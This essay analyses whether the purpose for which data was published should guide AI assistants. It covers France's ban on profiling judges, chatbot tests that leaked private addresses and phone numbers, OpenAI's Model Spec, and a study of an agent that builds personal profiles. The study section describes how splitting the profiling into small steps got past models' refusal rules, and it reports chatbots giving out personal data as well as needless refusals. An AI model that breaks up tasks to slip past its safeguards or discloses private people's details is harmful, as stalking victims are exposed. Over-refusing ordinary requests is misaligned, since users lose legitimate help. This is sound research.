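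## France's ban on profiling judges and the case for unrestricted reuse

EU countries now restrict who may read their company ownership registers. France, by contrast, lets anyone read court decisions online for free, usually with the judges' names included, but makes it a crime to use those names to study how the judges decide.

### What the ban covers

Article 33 of the law of 23 March 2019 requires French courts to make their decisions available free in electronic form. It also forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their "real or supposed" professional practices. President Macron's party proposed this wording in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000, the Penal Code's penalties for collecting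 personal data unlawfully. They can also face sanctions under data protection law.

Because of the words "or effect", the ban can apply to a doctoral student who wants to know whether judges treat foreigners differently. She may have no interest in any particular judge, but her work would still compare their practices. Replacing the names with code numbers in her thesis probably wouldn't help, because she would first have to use the names to sort the decisions by judge. The ban also has no threshold of scale, unlike the English rule on computational analysis.

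France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, said the ban applies to names in decisions that the courts publish electronically and aims to prevent profiling by data processing. On that reading, the ban does not cover a lawyer who has learned which judges are strict from twenty years in the same courtroom.

### SupraLegem and the case for the ban

The ban goes back to SupraLegem, a small search tool that Anthony Sypniewski and a colleague built in 2016 to help with tax work. It used machine learning to tag decisions by topic and by who had won. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, the colleague, who blogs as pommedeterresautee, writes that they were not trying to score judges. But an administrative judges' union told a Justice Ministry inquiry that the site had ranked judges by their decisions on foreigners. The union feared that people would label judges as for or against foreigners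 and that lawyers would use the labels to try to get judges taken off cases. The USM, a union of judges in the ordinary courts, worried that the media and court managers would start comparing judges, which could affect their careers.

In March 2019 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the ban for much the same reasons. It said profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to "strategies" for choosing a court, which would distort the working of justice. Some deputies had argued that knowing more about how judges decide would make litigants more equal. The court replied that the ban made no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not upset the balance between the parties.

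Its reasoning takes up three short paragraphs, which contain no discussion of freedom of expression or of whether a milder rule, such as a ban on publishing league tables, would have been enough. The EU's Court of Justice struck down open ownership registers because it thought a milder rule was available.

The worry about pressure is serious, partly because the numbers are easy to misread. A judge who happens to get the hopeless appeals will reject more appeals than a colleague, and an angry reader of a ranking won't adjust for that. The worry about choosing a court is weaker. People can still compare whole courts without naming judges, and litigants deciding where to sue mostly need to know about the court, since they don't normally get to pick the judge.

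### What the ban stops people finding out

Suppose one judge rejects nearly every appeal against expulsion, while another in the same building, with a similar mix of cases, allows a third of them. Whether a family stays in France then depends partly on which judge gets the case. No single hearing or judgment would reveal this, because seeing it requires grouping decisions by judge, which the ban forbids.

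SupraLegem's co-creator told the inquiry that judges' names did not improve the tool. This is plausible for finding tax precedents, but researchers studying differences between judges need to know who decided each case. Judges disagreed about names. pommedeterresautee quotes another union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, as telling the inquiry that judges "must not hide", although the union supported stronger anonymisation in sensitive areas.

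It is hard to tell how much research the ban has prevented. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure, because a university or start-up that takes legal advice will drop the project before there is anything to prosecute. The ban has also not ended the worry about ratings. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale called for a report on the risks of algorithmic analysis, including the rating of judges by legal technology companies.

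### From banning comparisons to removing names

Some judges wanted more than a ban on profiling. The judges' union USM says it warned in vain in 2018 about the risks of publishing names (USM, 2025). In June 2025, it and a union of court staff wrote to the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, asking him to have the names of all judges and clerks removed from published decisions (UNSA-SJ et USM, 2025). The unions pointed out that a new law on drug trafficking let prison officers be identified by a staff number.

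Article 10 of Darmanin's criminal justice bill would have granted this, and would also have applied to copies of decisions given to outsiders. It originally covered lawyers too, but the Senate removed them, according to an Assemblée nationale amendment to restore them.

In June 2026 the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, voted to delete Article 10. Opposition to the article came from parties that agree on very little. Writing for the communist-led group, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Amendement n° 26* that wealthy private firms could rebuild the missing information or keep their own databases, while citizens and independent researchers could not. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, thought that removing names would make case law harder to analyse. Deputies including Jean-Philippe Tanguy, of the far-right National Rally, argued in another amendment that judges rule in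 the name of the French people and so cannot be anonymous.

That vote was not final, because a joint committee of the two houses then drew up a common text. LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reports that the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 23 July 2026, and Lefebvre Dalloz's *Supplément au Code de procédure pénale 2027* (2026) gives the law the same date. Anyone building a tool that relies on French judges' names should first check the law's final text.

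Removing judges' names from published decisions protects them from people seeking revenge, but France's 2019 ban on profiling judges doesn't remove the names. A man who wants revenge on the judge who jailed his brother can still find her name in that decision. The ban doesn't forbid him to look for her house either, though other laws may. It forbids people to count and compare her rulings, which are the part of her life the public has the best claim to know about.

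### Publishers that protect themselves

The most serious objection to letting a publisher's purpose guide an AI assistant is that a publisher can choose a purpose that keeps people from examining the publisher itself.

France is a fairly mild example, since the judges did not write the rule. Their unions asked for protection, a ministry inquiry heard several sides, an elected parliament voted, and a court reviewed the result. An agency can add a sentence to its data portal without any of these steps. Suppose a police force publishes its complaint records "to help residents understand the complaints process". If an assistant treats that sentence as a limit, it will refuse to count complaints by officer, and the force will have the kind of protection that French judges got only through a criminal statute.

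One answer is to look at who benefits from the limit. The American ban on soliciting campaign donors protects the donors, who are private citizens, and not the Federal Election Commission. Limits on reusing English hearing lists protect defendants, some of them innocent, although HMCTS's caution about profiling judges is closer to the French ban. When a limit mainly shields the publisher or its staff from questions about their work, an assistant should give the limit itself very little weight but still take the danger to individuals seriously. A court clerk, for example, has hardly any power over the outcome of a case but can be threatened as easily as a judge.

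France's ban is a criminal law, so it carries more weight than a data portal's statement of purpose, whatever one thinks of its merits. If a user in Lyon asks an assistant to rank the judges of the administrative court by how often they reject foreigners' appeals, the assistant should tell her about the ban and offer to compare courts or types of case without naming judges. It might also point her to the parliamentary debate, since she may want to argue for changing the law. A user in Ohio who asks the same about local judges is not subject to the French ban, so the assistant should help him and warn him that the judges may have heard very different cases.

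### Whose purpose counts

So far, "the purpose" of a publication has mostly meant the reason given by the publisher or the law. For French court decisions, a single purpose is hard to find. The 2019 parliament wanted decisions to be open and judges to be free from profiling. Seven years later, the government proposed hiding judges' names, and the lower house voted against it. The judges' unions were divided. Even a single amendment can contain conflicting aims. In *Amendement n° CL721*, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) wrote that no European country removed judges' names at the time and that judges act as a public authority, but also that open data was meant to provide transparency, not to discredit the courts. A study that found real bias would do both.

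The legislature has the best claim to decide what is lawful, and its reasons deserve some respect because it usually has to listen to more than one side. An agency knows its own data better than anyone, so its notes are good evidence of what the figures mean and what risks its staff considered, but poor evidence of which questions outsiders should ask. The people in the records know most about how a use could hurt them. Their concerns should count heavily if they are defendants or tenants, and much less if they are officials who object to having their decisions in office compared.

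The public's claim is the hardest to define, because nobody can speak for the whole public. In France, it can draw on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to demand an account from every public agent. Left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale cited Article 15 in their amendment to delete Article 10. That right supports helping members of the public study a judge's rulings, but not helping them find her address.

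### Reuse for any purpose

The open data movement lets no one's purpose limit how data is reused, so it doesn't need to decide whose purpose counts. Under the Open Definition, maintained by the Open Knowledge Foundation, data is open only if anyone may use, change and share it for any purpose. A publisher may require credit, or require people to share adapted versions on the same terms, but may not rule out any field of activity. New York's payroll file comes close to this standard. American donor records fail it because commercial use is banned, and judges' names in French decisions fail it because profiling is banned. Government licences such as the UK's Open Government Licence and France's Licence Ouverte follow the same idea and allow commercial reuse if the source is named.

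The main argument for unrestricted reuse is that publishers cannot foresee which uses will be valuable. In 2016 the data analyst Ben Wellington analyzed New York City's open parking ticket data for his blog, I Quant NY. He found that police were fining drivers for parking beside certain pedestrian ramps, where a rule change had made parking legal. The tickets he identified came to roughly $1.7 million a year. The police department acknowledged that its officers had misunderstood the rule and said it was correcting the problem.

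No police department would have listed finding its own mistakes among the approved uses of its ticket data, so the case supports both the open data position and the objection about self-protection. But Wellington needed only the places, dates and offences, not the identities of the cars' owners. The example is a good reason to let people use public data in ways nobody planned, but a much weaker reason to insist that they be free to use the names in it.

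The UK's Open Government Licence itself does not cover personal data, though it lets people exploit other information commercially and combine it with other data. Like the Open Justice Licence, it can give away only the publisher's own rights. Even a licence to use data for any purpose therefore removes only the publisher's claims, and the people described may have claims of their own. An assistant can't treat an open licence as permission for whatever a user wants to do with a named person's record.

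Recent campaigns for open access mostly don't address this problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, backs the Open Courts Act of 2026, which would replace PACER, the US courts' online system for federal court filings, and abolish the fees for reading them. Mullin (2026) makes the group's case in *Court Records Should Be Free*, arguing that court records belong to the public and that fees keep people on low incomes from seeing "the work produced by our own public servants". The case is strong, but the filings also name people who are not public servants, such as debtors and people suing their employers, and a fee gives them a little of the protection that the trip to the courthouse used to give. Abolishing the fees is probably still right, since data brokers can afford them more easily than tenants, who often can't.

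The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that favours light regulation, wants governments to regulate harmful AI outputs and leave training data alone. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* accepts that AI systems can analyse public information in ways the publisher did not anticipate, but argues that this does not justify restricting what developers collect. For an assistant, this is close to the view that the purpose of publication is irrelevant and only harm matters.

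The difficulty is saying which outputs are harmful. ITIF offers a ban on disclosing non-public personal information as an example of a suitable rule. An assistant could compile a file on a private person entirely from public pages and still comply with that rule, though ITIF notes that AI agents can assemble detailed profiles from scattered sources.

ITIF also gives publishers more control than its general position suggests. It proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers who follow certain practices, including respecting machine-readable signals that a website is off limits to crawlers. A newspaper could use such a signal to protect its articles, and so could a court that didn't want its judges compared, without the need for a new law.

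## Home addresses in public records: what chatbots do and what their rules say

France's ban on profiling judges doesn't prohibit searching for a judge's home, and in much of the United States that search would be easy. County property tax websites list who owns each home, and many let visitors search by the owner's name. Voter rolls and court filings often contain addresses too. People-search sites, a kind of data broker, copy these records, link them to names and sell the results for a few dollars or less. Since late 2025, journalists and campaigners have been testing whether chatbots will provide the same information for free.

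### What the tests found

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Some prompts were just a name and the word "address". Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok gave ten correct and current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four correct workplaces. In about a dozen cases it gave details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused once. Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses that nobody had asked for.

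Grok almost never refused, so it had no effective safeguard against this request at the time. That is the firmest result. The share of correct addresses is much less certain. If the names had been a random sample, ten out of 33 would fit a true rate from about 17% to 47%. The sample probably wasn't random, because the journalists had to know the right addresses to check the answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar prompts, but Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many prompts were tried.

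A month later Justin Sherman, a scholar at the campaign group EPIC, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address". *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that all four refused. But the question named nobody, so the chatbots had no address to give. The refusals show how the chatbots describe their policies, which may differ from what they do when given a real person's name.

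He followed up by asking Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find an address. Gemini named four people-search services and explained that county tax websites list homeowners' mailing addresses and usually allow searches by name. ChatGPT listed kinds of sources, including property records, court filings and data brokers, and named ten brokers when he asked for them.

In 2026 the Gizmodo reporter Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number and got nearly the opposite ranking (Novak 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). Grok refused, even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death. Claude refused after he claimed to have forgotten a number that Novak had once given him. Perplexity withheld the number but gave out his username on Signal, a messaging app. Gemini refused and suggested two email addresses that he had made public himself. ChatGPT gave him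 an old home address and a number he had used for many years but no longer had.

xAI may have tightened Grok after the bad publicity, but these tests cannot show it. Futurism wanted the addresses of private people, and Novak wanted the phone number of a journalist. Companies also update their chatbots every few months, so a result from January may not hold by December. And none of the tests scored the chatbots on requests they ought to grant. A chatbot that refused every question about every person would have got full marks.

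Larger studies may follow. Yael Eiger, a doctoral student, and two collaborators are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). *MIT Technology Review* covered their work in May 2026. Novak repeats one case from that article, of a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

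In a similar case, an engineer in Spain had at least eight misdirected contacts in three months after Gemini and ChatGPT gave customers his number as that of pharmacies and other businesses, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (November 2026). The customers' requests were proper, so a rule about privacy or purpose would not have led either chatbot to refuse. Checking the number against the pharmacy's own website might have caught the mistake.

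### A phone number in a freedom of information request

ChatGPT seems to have found Novak's number in a PDF of a freedom of information request he sent in 2016 to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. People put such requests online so that others can see what someone asked an agency and perhaps what it answered. The requester's phone number and address are there so that the agency can reply, and they became public because nobody blacked them out.

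The purpose of publication is more useful here than it was with New York's payroll file, because it distinguishes between parts of a single document. The assistant can use the PDF to answer fully when a user asks what Novak wanted from the agency, but the purpose of putting the PDF online gives it no reason to provide Novak's phone number. An assistant that treated the whole document as public would give out the number, and one that treated it as private would refuse to discuss Novak's request.

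The same kind of detail can be incidental in one document and essential in another. An objection to a building project often includes the objector's address, which matters because it shows whether the objector lives close enough to be affected. A user's question can also make a detail relevant. If a reporter suspects that one company has filed dozens of information requests under different names, a shared return address is evidence. The assistant could tell the reporter that the addresses match without printing them.

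The agency no longer needed Novak's number once it had dealt with his request, but the PDF was still online ten years later. Phone companies also reassign old numbers, so the person who gets the calls may have had nothing to do with the document.

All of this assumes that the assistant has access to the source of a detail. But a model can also reproduce a phone number from its training data, with no document to indicate why the number was published. A plain rule against giving out personal phone numbers would still work in that case.

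### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public statement of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the privacy rule tells models not to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Whether information counts as private "depends in part on context". (Blockchain News mentions a later version, from December 2025, which added protections for teenagers.)

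OpenAI explains the rule mostly through examples. A user in Toronto should get the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number. A user who asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, should get a list with contact details, because people who sell a service want customers to reach them.

In another example, a user who hopes to arrange a business partnership asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and card details of everyone at a company called Acme. OpenAI wants the model to withhold the private details and suggest a better way to approach the company. In the answer OpenAI marks as a violation, the model would take the employees' home addresses from Chicago's property information map. The map is a public record, so OpenAI clearly doesn't think that publishing an address makes every use of it acceptable. But that answer also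 involves guessing email addresses and hunting for Social Security numbers, so the example doesn't show whether looking up one owner on the map would be a violation.

The privacy rule does not mention why the information was published. Its examples depend on the type of information and the role of the person it describes, two of the five parameters of contextual integrity. Purpose could count as part of "context", but OpenAI gives no example of that.

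Context helps decide whether a detail is private, but once the detail counts as private, a good reason for wanting it makes no difference. OpenAI writes that there is no "good cause" exception to its policies on restricted and sensitive content, which includes sensitive personal data. The privacy rule is also one of its "root" rules, which users and developers cannot override. So if a law firm builds a tool on one of OpenAI's models to find defendants, it is not supposed to be able to switch the rule off.

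OpenAI's rules make an exception for material that users supply themselves. If a user uploads a PDF of an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, OpenAI wants the model to make it because the user already has the information and could convert it with other software. The exception does not cover links, so a user who uploads a county's property file can have it sorted by owner, but one who pastes a link to the same file may not get the private details in it.

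That reasoning is persuasive for a user who wants to call a few old classmates. But graduates usually give their numbers to a directory so that other graduates can reach them, and a spreadsheet of those numbers would also be useful to a telemarketer. An assistant that considered the directory's purpose would at least notice the difference between these two users, though it often couldn't tell which one it was helping.

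OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, not a claim about how models behave now. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tested several models on 596 prompts that covered the whole document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts covered 225 separate points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so the results show little about privacy in particular. The tests also used everyday text conversations, not tasks in which a model uses tools such as web search, so a model could score well and still give out Novak's number after finding it online.

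Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of behavioural principles (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *SpecEval*). According to Harrison Dupré, xAI says in Grok's model card (a document describing the system and its safeguards) that filters reject certain classes of harmful request, but it doesn't list requests for personal information among them. Its terms of service forbid users to violate anyone's privacy, but that puts the duty on the user, and the terms are unlikely to deter a stalker.

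### Needless refusal

OpenAI counts several refusals as violations in the same examples. A model breaks the rules if it withholds the phone number of the Toronto mayor's office as private information, or if it cites privacy to refuse a request about estate agents who advertise. A flat refusal is wrong even in the Acme case, because the model could help with the user's harmless aim in another way.

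These mistakes come from applying a rule to the wording of a request. A phone number is often private, so a cautious model refuses any request that contains the words "phone number". Ahmed and colleagues found a similar problem when they used AI models to judge whether other models followed OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm. The judges marked answers as violations for giving CPR instructions, which the rule's wording seemed to discourage, even though CPR could have saved the person's life.

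Sherman objects to chatbots telling users where to find addresses, because abusers have used people-search sites for decades to find, assault and even murder people, and clear instructions make this easier. He accepts that a search engine would lead to the same sites. But directions to public records also help people who want to check a property tax bill or find out who owns the derelict house next door.

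Chatbots should be able to explain what a county assessor's website contains. It is harder to defend a chatbot that refuses to give a user an address and then lists people-search sites. The refusal does little good if the next answer tells the user how to get around it, and Gemini named the sites without being asked.

### A process server, a home buyer and a stalker

Suppose three people ask an assistant about US property records. A process server, who delivers court papers, wants to know where a defendant lives. A home buyer wants to know who owns a house she has seen for sale. A stalker wants the address of a woman who has moved away from him.

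A chatbot that follows a rule based on the type of information treats home addresses as private and refuses both the process server and the stalker. The rule is less clear about the buyer, who already has the address and is asking for a name. Read strictly, it would require the chatbot to refuse her too, because the answer still tells her where a named person lives.

Her request is different because of why counties make property records public. They do so largely so that owners can compare their tax assessments with their neighbours' and buyers can check that a seller owns the house. Both uses start from a property. The buyer is therefore using the records much as the county intended, and the assistant should help her. It can leave out the owner's mailing address if it differs from the property's, because she can reach the seller through the agent.

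But the direction of the search is only a clue. A man who has followed a woman home from a bar knows her address and wants her name. His question would look the same as the buyer's unless he also asked whether she lived alone.

The purpose for which data was published is a bad reason to refuse the process server help, as it was with the credit union that wanted to reach low-paid city workers. Counties don't publish tax records to help people deliver lawsuits, but courts depend on someone delivering them. The better reason to refuse him is that the assistant has only his word for who he is, as with the self-described journalist in Tallinn, and a stalker could say the same. Refusing does little harm to a professional, since he can pay for databases made for his trade.

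It could do more harm to a tenant who is suing her landlord's company for a deposit and cannot afford a lawyer. But she can use a different record. US states generally require a company to name an agent, with a street address, to receive legal papers. The owner of a small company may well name himself and give his home address. Under a strict rule about home addresses, the assistant would refuse to read her the entry, even though the state published it so that people in her position could deliver their papers. This is a strong case for using a record's purpose to license assistance. A former partner could use the same entry to find the landlord. That danger is real, but owners can usually reduce it by paying a commercial agent to be listed instead.

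A rule based on the type of information works best against a stalker, because it doesn't depend on finding out what he wants. If he admits his aim, a chatbot following any sensible rule will refuse him, and OpenAI tells its models to withhold even information they would have given to someone else. But he will usually just type a name and the word "address", as Futurism did. OpenAI also tells its models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. ChatGPT came close to doing this with Sherman when it offered to help determine whether his reason was "appropriate and legal".

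People-search sites create a further problem for a rule based on purpose, because their purpose is to let anyone find anyone. An assistant that took each publisher's purpose at face value would hesitate to search the county's tax website for a woman's name but would willingly read her address from a broker that had copied it from the county. This matters in practice because, according to Sherman, Futurism's screenshots show a data broker credited as the source of some addresses Grok gave out. The purpose of the original record is what matters, but a broker's page may not identify that record.

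The phone book poses the opposite problem, because it was published for a legitimate purpose. Novak points out that American cities used to distribute one to every home, listing nearly everyone's number and address. Someone who found a scanned directory from 1995 could truthfully say it was published to help people get in touch. But the people in it agreed to be listed when a stranger needed the right city's book to find them, and many would object to a chatbot giving out their entries now.

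For these reasons, an assistant should normally refuse to find a private person's home address from their name, whatever record contains it. The purpose of publication can justify exceptions, such as the landlord's entry, which a public body published so that people could reach him at that address. The assistant should still refuse the tenant if she says she wants to go there at night and frighten him.

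## Personal profiles assembled from many public sources

A developer can write a rule about home addresses because each is a single fact, usually from a single record. Profiles are harder to write rules about because an AI agent can build one by combining dozens of public pages that may each be harmless. This problem is called aggregation, or the mosaic effect, and American courts faced it long before chatbots existed.

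### The FBI's criminal histories

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The FBI compiles rap sheets, which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, and by 1989 it had them on more than 24 million people. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, asked for the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the rap sheets after the men had died, but refused to release the fourth, Charles Medico's.

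According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the requesters had sued in 1979 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. They argued that they wanted only information that was already on the public record somewhere.

The Court ruled unanimously for the government. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "a vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. Schulz's reference entry on the case, *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, explains the resulting idea of practical obscurity, which holds that criminal records can be so hard to find that the law should recognise a person's interest in keeping the collected details from the public.

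Stevens recognised that interest for two main reasons. The government had spent money compiling the records, which suggested that people couldn't easily get them any other way. Congress had also allowed the FBI to share rap sheets only with particular recipients, such as police forces, banks and nuclear power companies, and 47 states restricted access to their own summaries.

He then looked to the law's purpose to decide whether the public interest in Medico's record justified releasing it. Congress passed FOIA so that people could see what their government was doing. Medico's convictions, if he had any, would not show how the congressman had behaved or why the Defense Department had awarded the contracts. The reporters could ask the department for its own records on the contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court also held that a requester's reasons don't count, because anything the FBI must tell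 a reporter it must also tell a landlord, a lender or someone who is merely suspicious.

The majority turned this into a blanket rule for private citizens' rap sheets. Justices Harry Blackmun and William Brennan accepted the result but not the rule, and Blackmun asked about a candidate for Congress who had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier. The majority had treated Medico as a private citizen even though he was an officer of a company with defence contracts, which weakens the possible reply that a candidate isn't one.

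In *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice welcomed the "narrowed concept" of public interest. Cameron and Daugherty complained in *One opinion spoils spirit of federal access law* (2001) that agencies had relied on the Reporters Committee ruling to curtail press access ever since. The ruling's argument about purpose protected one man from exposure, but it also gave officials a new reason to withhold records.

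The ruling has two limits that matter for AI. It lets the government keep its own compilation private, but doesn't stop anyone else from visiting the courthouses and making another. Its argument also depends partly on how much work that would take, and if an agent can search every online court docket in a few minutes, the records are no longer obscure in practice. The better reading is that the privacy interest remains even then, since Stevens also wrote that a compilation can affect privacy more than all its separate pieces do. On this reading, the difficulty of searching protected the interest but was never the reason for it.

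### An agent that starts from a name

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how little work it now takes to assemble a personal profile from public sources. They built an agent called IcebergExplorer, which starts with a person's name and main affiliation, such as a university. It writes search queries, scores the results for relevance and novelty, and reads the promising pages, including any photos. It checks that each page is about the right person, updates its list of facts, looks for conclusions it can draw by combining facts, and plans its next searches to fill the gaps. It repeats this process up to five times.

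The main test covered 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. Chen and colleagues regard this as close to a worst case because researchers have unusually many public pages about them. Two people checked every fact by hand between them. They both labelled about 30% of the sample and agreed on more than 95% of that shared portion. In a further test, 30 volunteers from various occupations checked the facts about themselves.

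| Who did the profiling | Whom they profiled | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Researchers | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | Researchers | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | Researchers | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | Volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |
| Three doctoral students | Researchers | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

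Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy, within 10 minutes, for less than $3, but these figures come from different runs. The run priced at under $3 used Gemini and took 21 minutes, while the fast and accurate runs were GPT-4o's and the one with volunteers. This hardly changes the conclusion, since 21 minutes is still fast enough for a stalker.

The accuracy figures may depend a good deal on who does the checking. GPT-4.1 scored 79% when the research team checked its facts about researchers and 92% when volunteers checked facts about themselves. Even at 93% accuracy, about seven of the 96 statements about each person were wrong.

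The "human experts" in the comparison were doctoral students in computer science, and a professional investigator might have done better. The students found slightly more web pages per person than the Gemini agent (14.6 against 12.8), so the agent's advantage came from drawing more facts from each page.

Chen and colleagues sort these facts into three tiers. The first is information that a page states outright, such as an email address. The second is what a model can infer from one source. For example, someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute probably lives in Melbourne. The third, aggregated mosaic information, appears in no single source. One volunteer's homepage linked to a social media account about hobbies. The agent combined location tags from cafés near the volunteer's workplace, weekend posts from another city and reviews of expensive restaurants. From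 these it worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all three.

In a separate survey, 60 people rated how invasive each tier would be in settings such as dating and the workplace. They rated mosaic information as significantly more invasive than inferences from one source. But they disagreed widely about whether a stranger who profiles someone from public data invades that person's privacy. They seem to have been more certain that they disliked the finished profile than that reading the pages was wrong. Chen and colleagues recruited the participants through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, so other groups may respond differently.

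### Why the defences failed

Chen and colleagues added a rule against helping to profile private individuals to four models' standing instructions and tested it at four stages of the agent's work. The only requests it blocked were about 7% of those made to GPT-4o at one stage. They also tried hiding text on a person's own page to distract the agent or feed it false facts, which worked at most 0.23% of the time. They suggest that publishers could remove hidden data from photos, avoid linking people's accounts and leave out full names where possible, but they did not test these measures.

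The instructions probably failed because each step, such as scoring a search result or tidying a list of facts, looks like ordinary research rather than profiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request for a profile in its own "deep research" mode, but only 3% of the time when IcebergExplorer divided up the work. The deep research product may also have had safeguards that the bare model lacked. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search better, refuse more often, or both.

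### The publishers' reasons

Chen and colleagues explain the harm partly by a change in purpose. Universities, employers and community groups publish pages to promote themselves, keep an archive or inform people, as when a newsletter announces scholarship winners. A stranger who builds a profile from these pages uses them in a way the publishers did not foresee. Chen and colleagues treat the limited purpose as part of the transmission principle in contextual integrity, so the stranger breaches that principle.

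The claim fits one of their examples, in which a student in China complained on social media that her university's promotional posts gave prize-winners' names, courses, classes and photos, and that a teacher had dismissed her objections. Anyone with her name and region could find her. Three quarters of the volunteers also found information that someone had published without their consent. That matters in European law too, because the EU's data protection board (EDPB, 2024) says people's reasonable expectations may depend partly on whether they know their data is online. It treats public availability as only one factor.

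But Chen and colleagues did not ask any publishers what they intended, and the claim fits many of their other sources badly. People put up LinkedIn pages and academic homepages largely so that strangers can find and assess them. A recruiter who summarizes a researcher's career from her homepage, publication list and code is using them roughly as the researcher hoped.

Purpose is a weak guide here even when every publisher's intention is clear. Suppose a user asks about a primary school teacher. Her school names her so parents know who teaches their children. Her running club posts results so members can compare times, her choir posts its rehearsal schedule for singers and audience, and a local paper reports that she volunteers at a hospice on Sundays. Looking up any one of these seems to fit the reason it was published, but together they show where she will be on most days of the week.

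An assistant that checks purpose one source at a time will approve every lookup and end up with a profile that no publisher intended. Checking the combined profile doesn't work either, because nobody published it and it therefore has no original purpose to compare with the request. The assistant could treat that as a mismatch and refuse, but it would then also have to refuse to help with an obituary or a history of a town council, which combine sources in ways their publishers never considered. Stevens did not have to ask why each courthouse kept its files open, because a single law governed the release of the whole rap sheet.

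### Three repairs

An assistant could judge the finished profile by asking whether it should hand it over if it already existed as one document, wherever the pieces came from. The Supreme Court judged the rap sheet this way, and OpenAI does something similar when it tries to keep sites that mainly aggregate personal information out of its training data. This approach also fits the survey, in which people objected more to the combination than to the pieces. Its weakness is that the assistant has to predict the finished profile before gathering the parts. That is feasible when the assistant plans the whole search, but much harder when somebody else's software gives the model one step at a time, as in IcebergExplorer.

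A stricter repair would require every source's purpose to fit, so a single source that didn't fit would rule out the profile. If each source independently has a 90% chance of fitting, the chance that all 13 fit is about 25% (0.9^13), and 13 is roughly the number of pages the Gemini agent used per person. The rule therefore penalises thorough research, which is often fairer to the person concerned. It also allows a dossier built entirely from people-search sites, because those sites exist to be used this way.

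The remaining option is to ask what the profile is for. Roemmich and Schaub would make purpose one of the parameters of contextual integrity. The Supreme Court refused to consider a requester's purpose under FOIA because a record that one person can demand is open to everyone. That objection is weaker for an assistant, whose answer goes to one user, although anyone can claim the same purpose. Congress considered what recipients needed when it let banks and nuclear licensees see rap sheets, but the government could easily identify those recipients. A chatbot usually can't confirm who its user is, as with the supposed journalist in Tallinn.

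### A company director

Suppose an investor is about to put $200,000 into a building firm and asks an assistant for a due-diligence report on its director, covering his other companies, past insolvencies, lawsuits and conflicts of interest.

The finished report is acceptable if it covers only these subjects, because they concern how he runs businesses and she is about to trust him with money. It would not be acceptable if it also included his children's school or his health.

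The report would be worse if it could use only sources published for a matching purpose. The company register qualifies, since it exists partly so that people know whom they are dealing with. An old university newsletter shows that the director rowed in the same crew as the owner of the firm's main supplier. The university published it to celebrate a race, so it doesn't qualify, but it may be the only sign that the two men know each other. Chen and colleagues worry about unforeseen uses of this kind, but here the use is beneficial.

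Asking what the report is for works well, mainly because the assistant can use the answer to decide what to leave out. The investor's stated aim covers the insolvencies but not the director's weekend routine. If she is lying, she still gets only a report on his business record, so the assistant relies less on her honesty than it would if it shared something sensitive because of her stated aim.

The same reasoning applies to criminal convictions. Stevens wrote that helping someone decide whether to extend credit to Medico was outside FOIA's purpose, but he meant only that the FBI didn't have to release records for that reason. The assistant can report a fraud conviction it finds in court records or the press, and leave out an arrest for a student prank.

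Errors matter more than usual in such a report, because a false report of insolvency could make the director lose the deal. Even the FBI's rap sheets sometimes contained information about other people with similar names. The assistant should give a source for each statement and label its own inferences.

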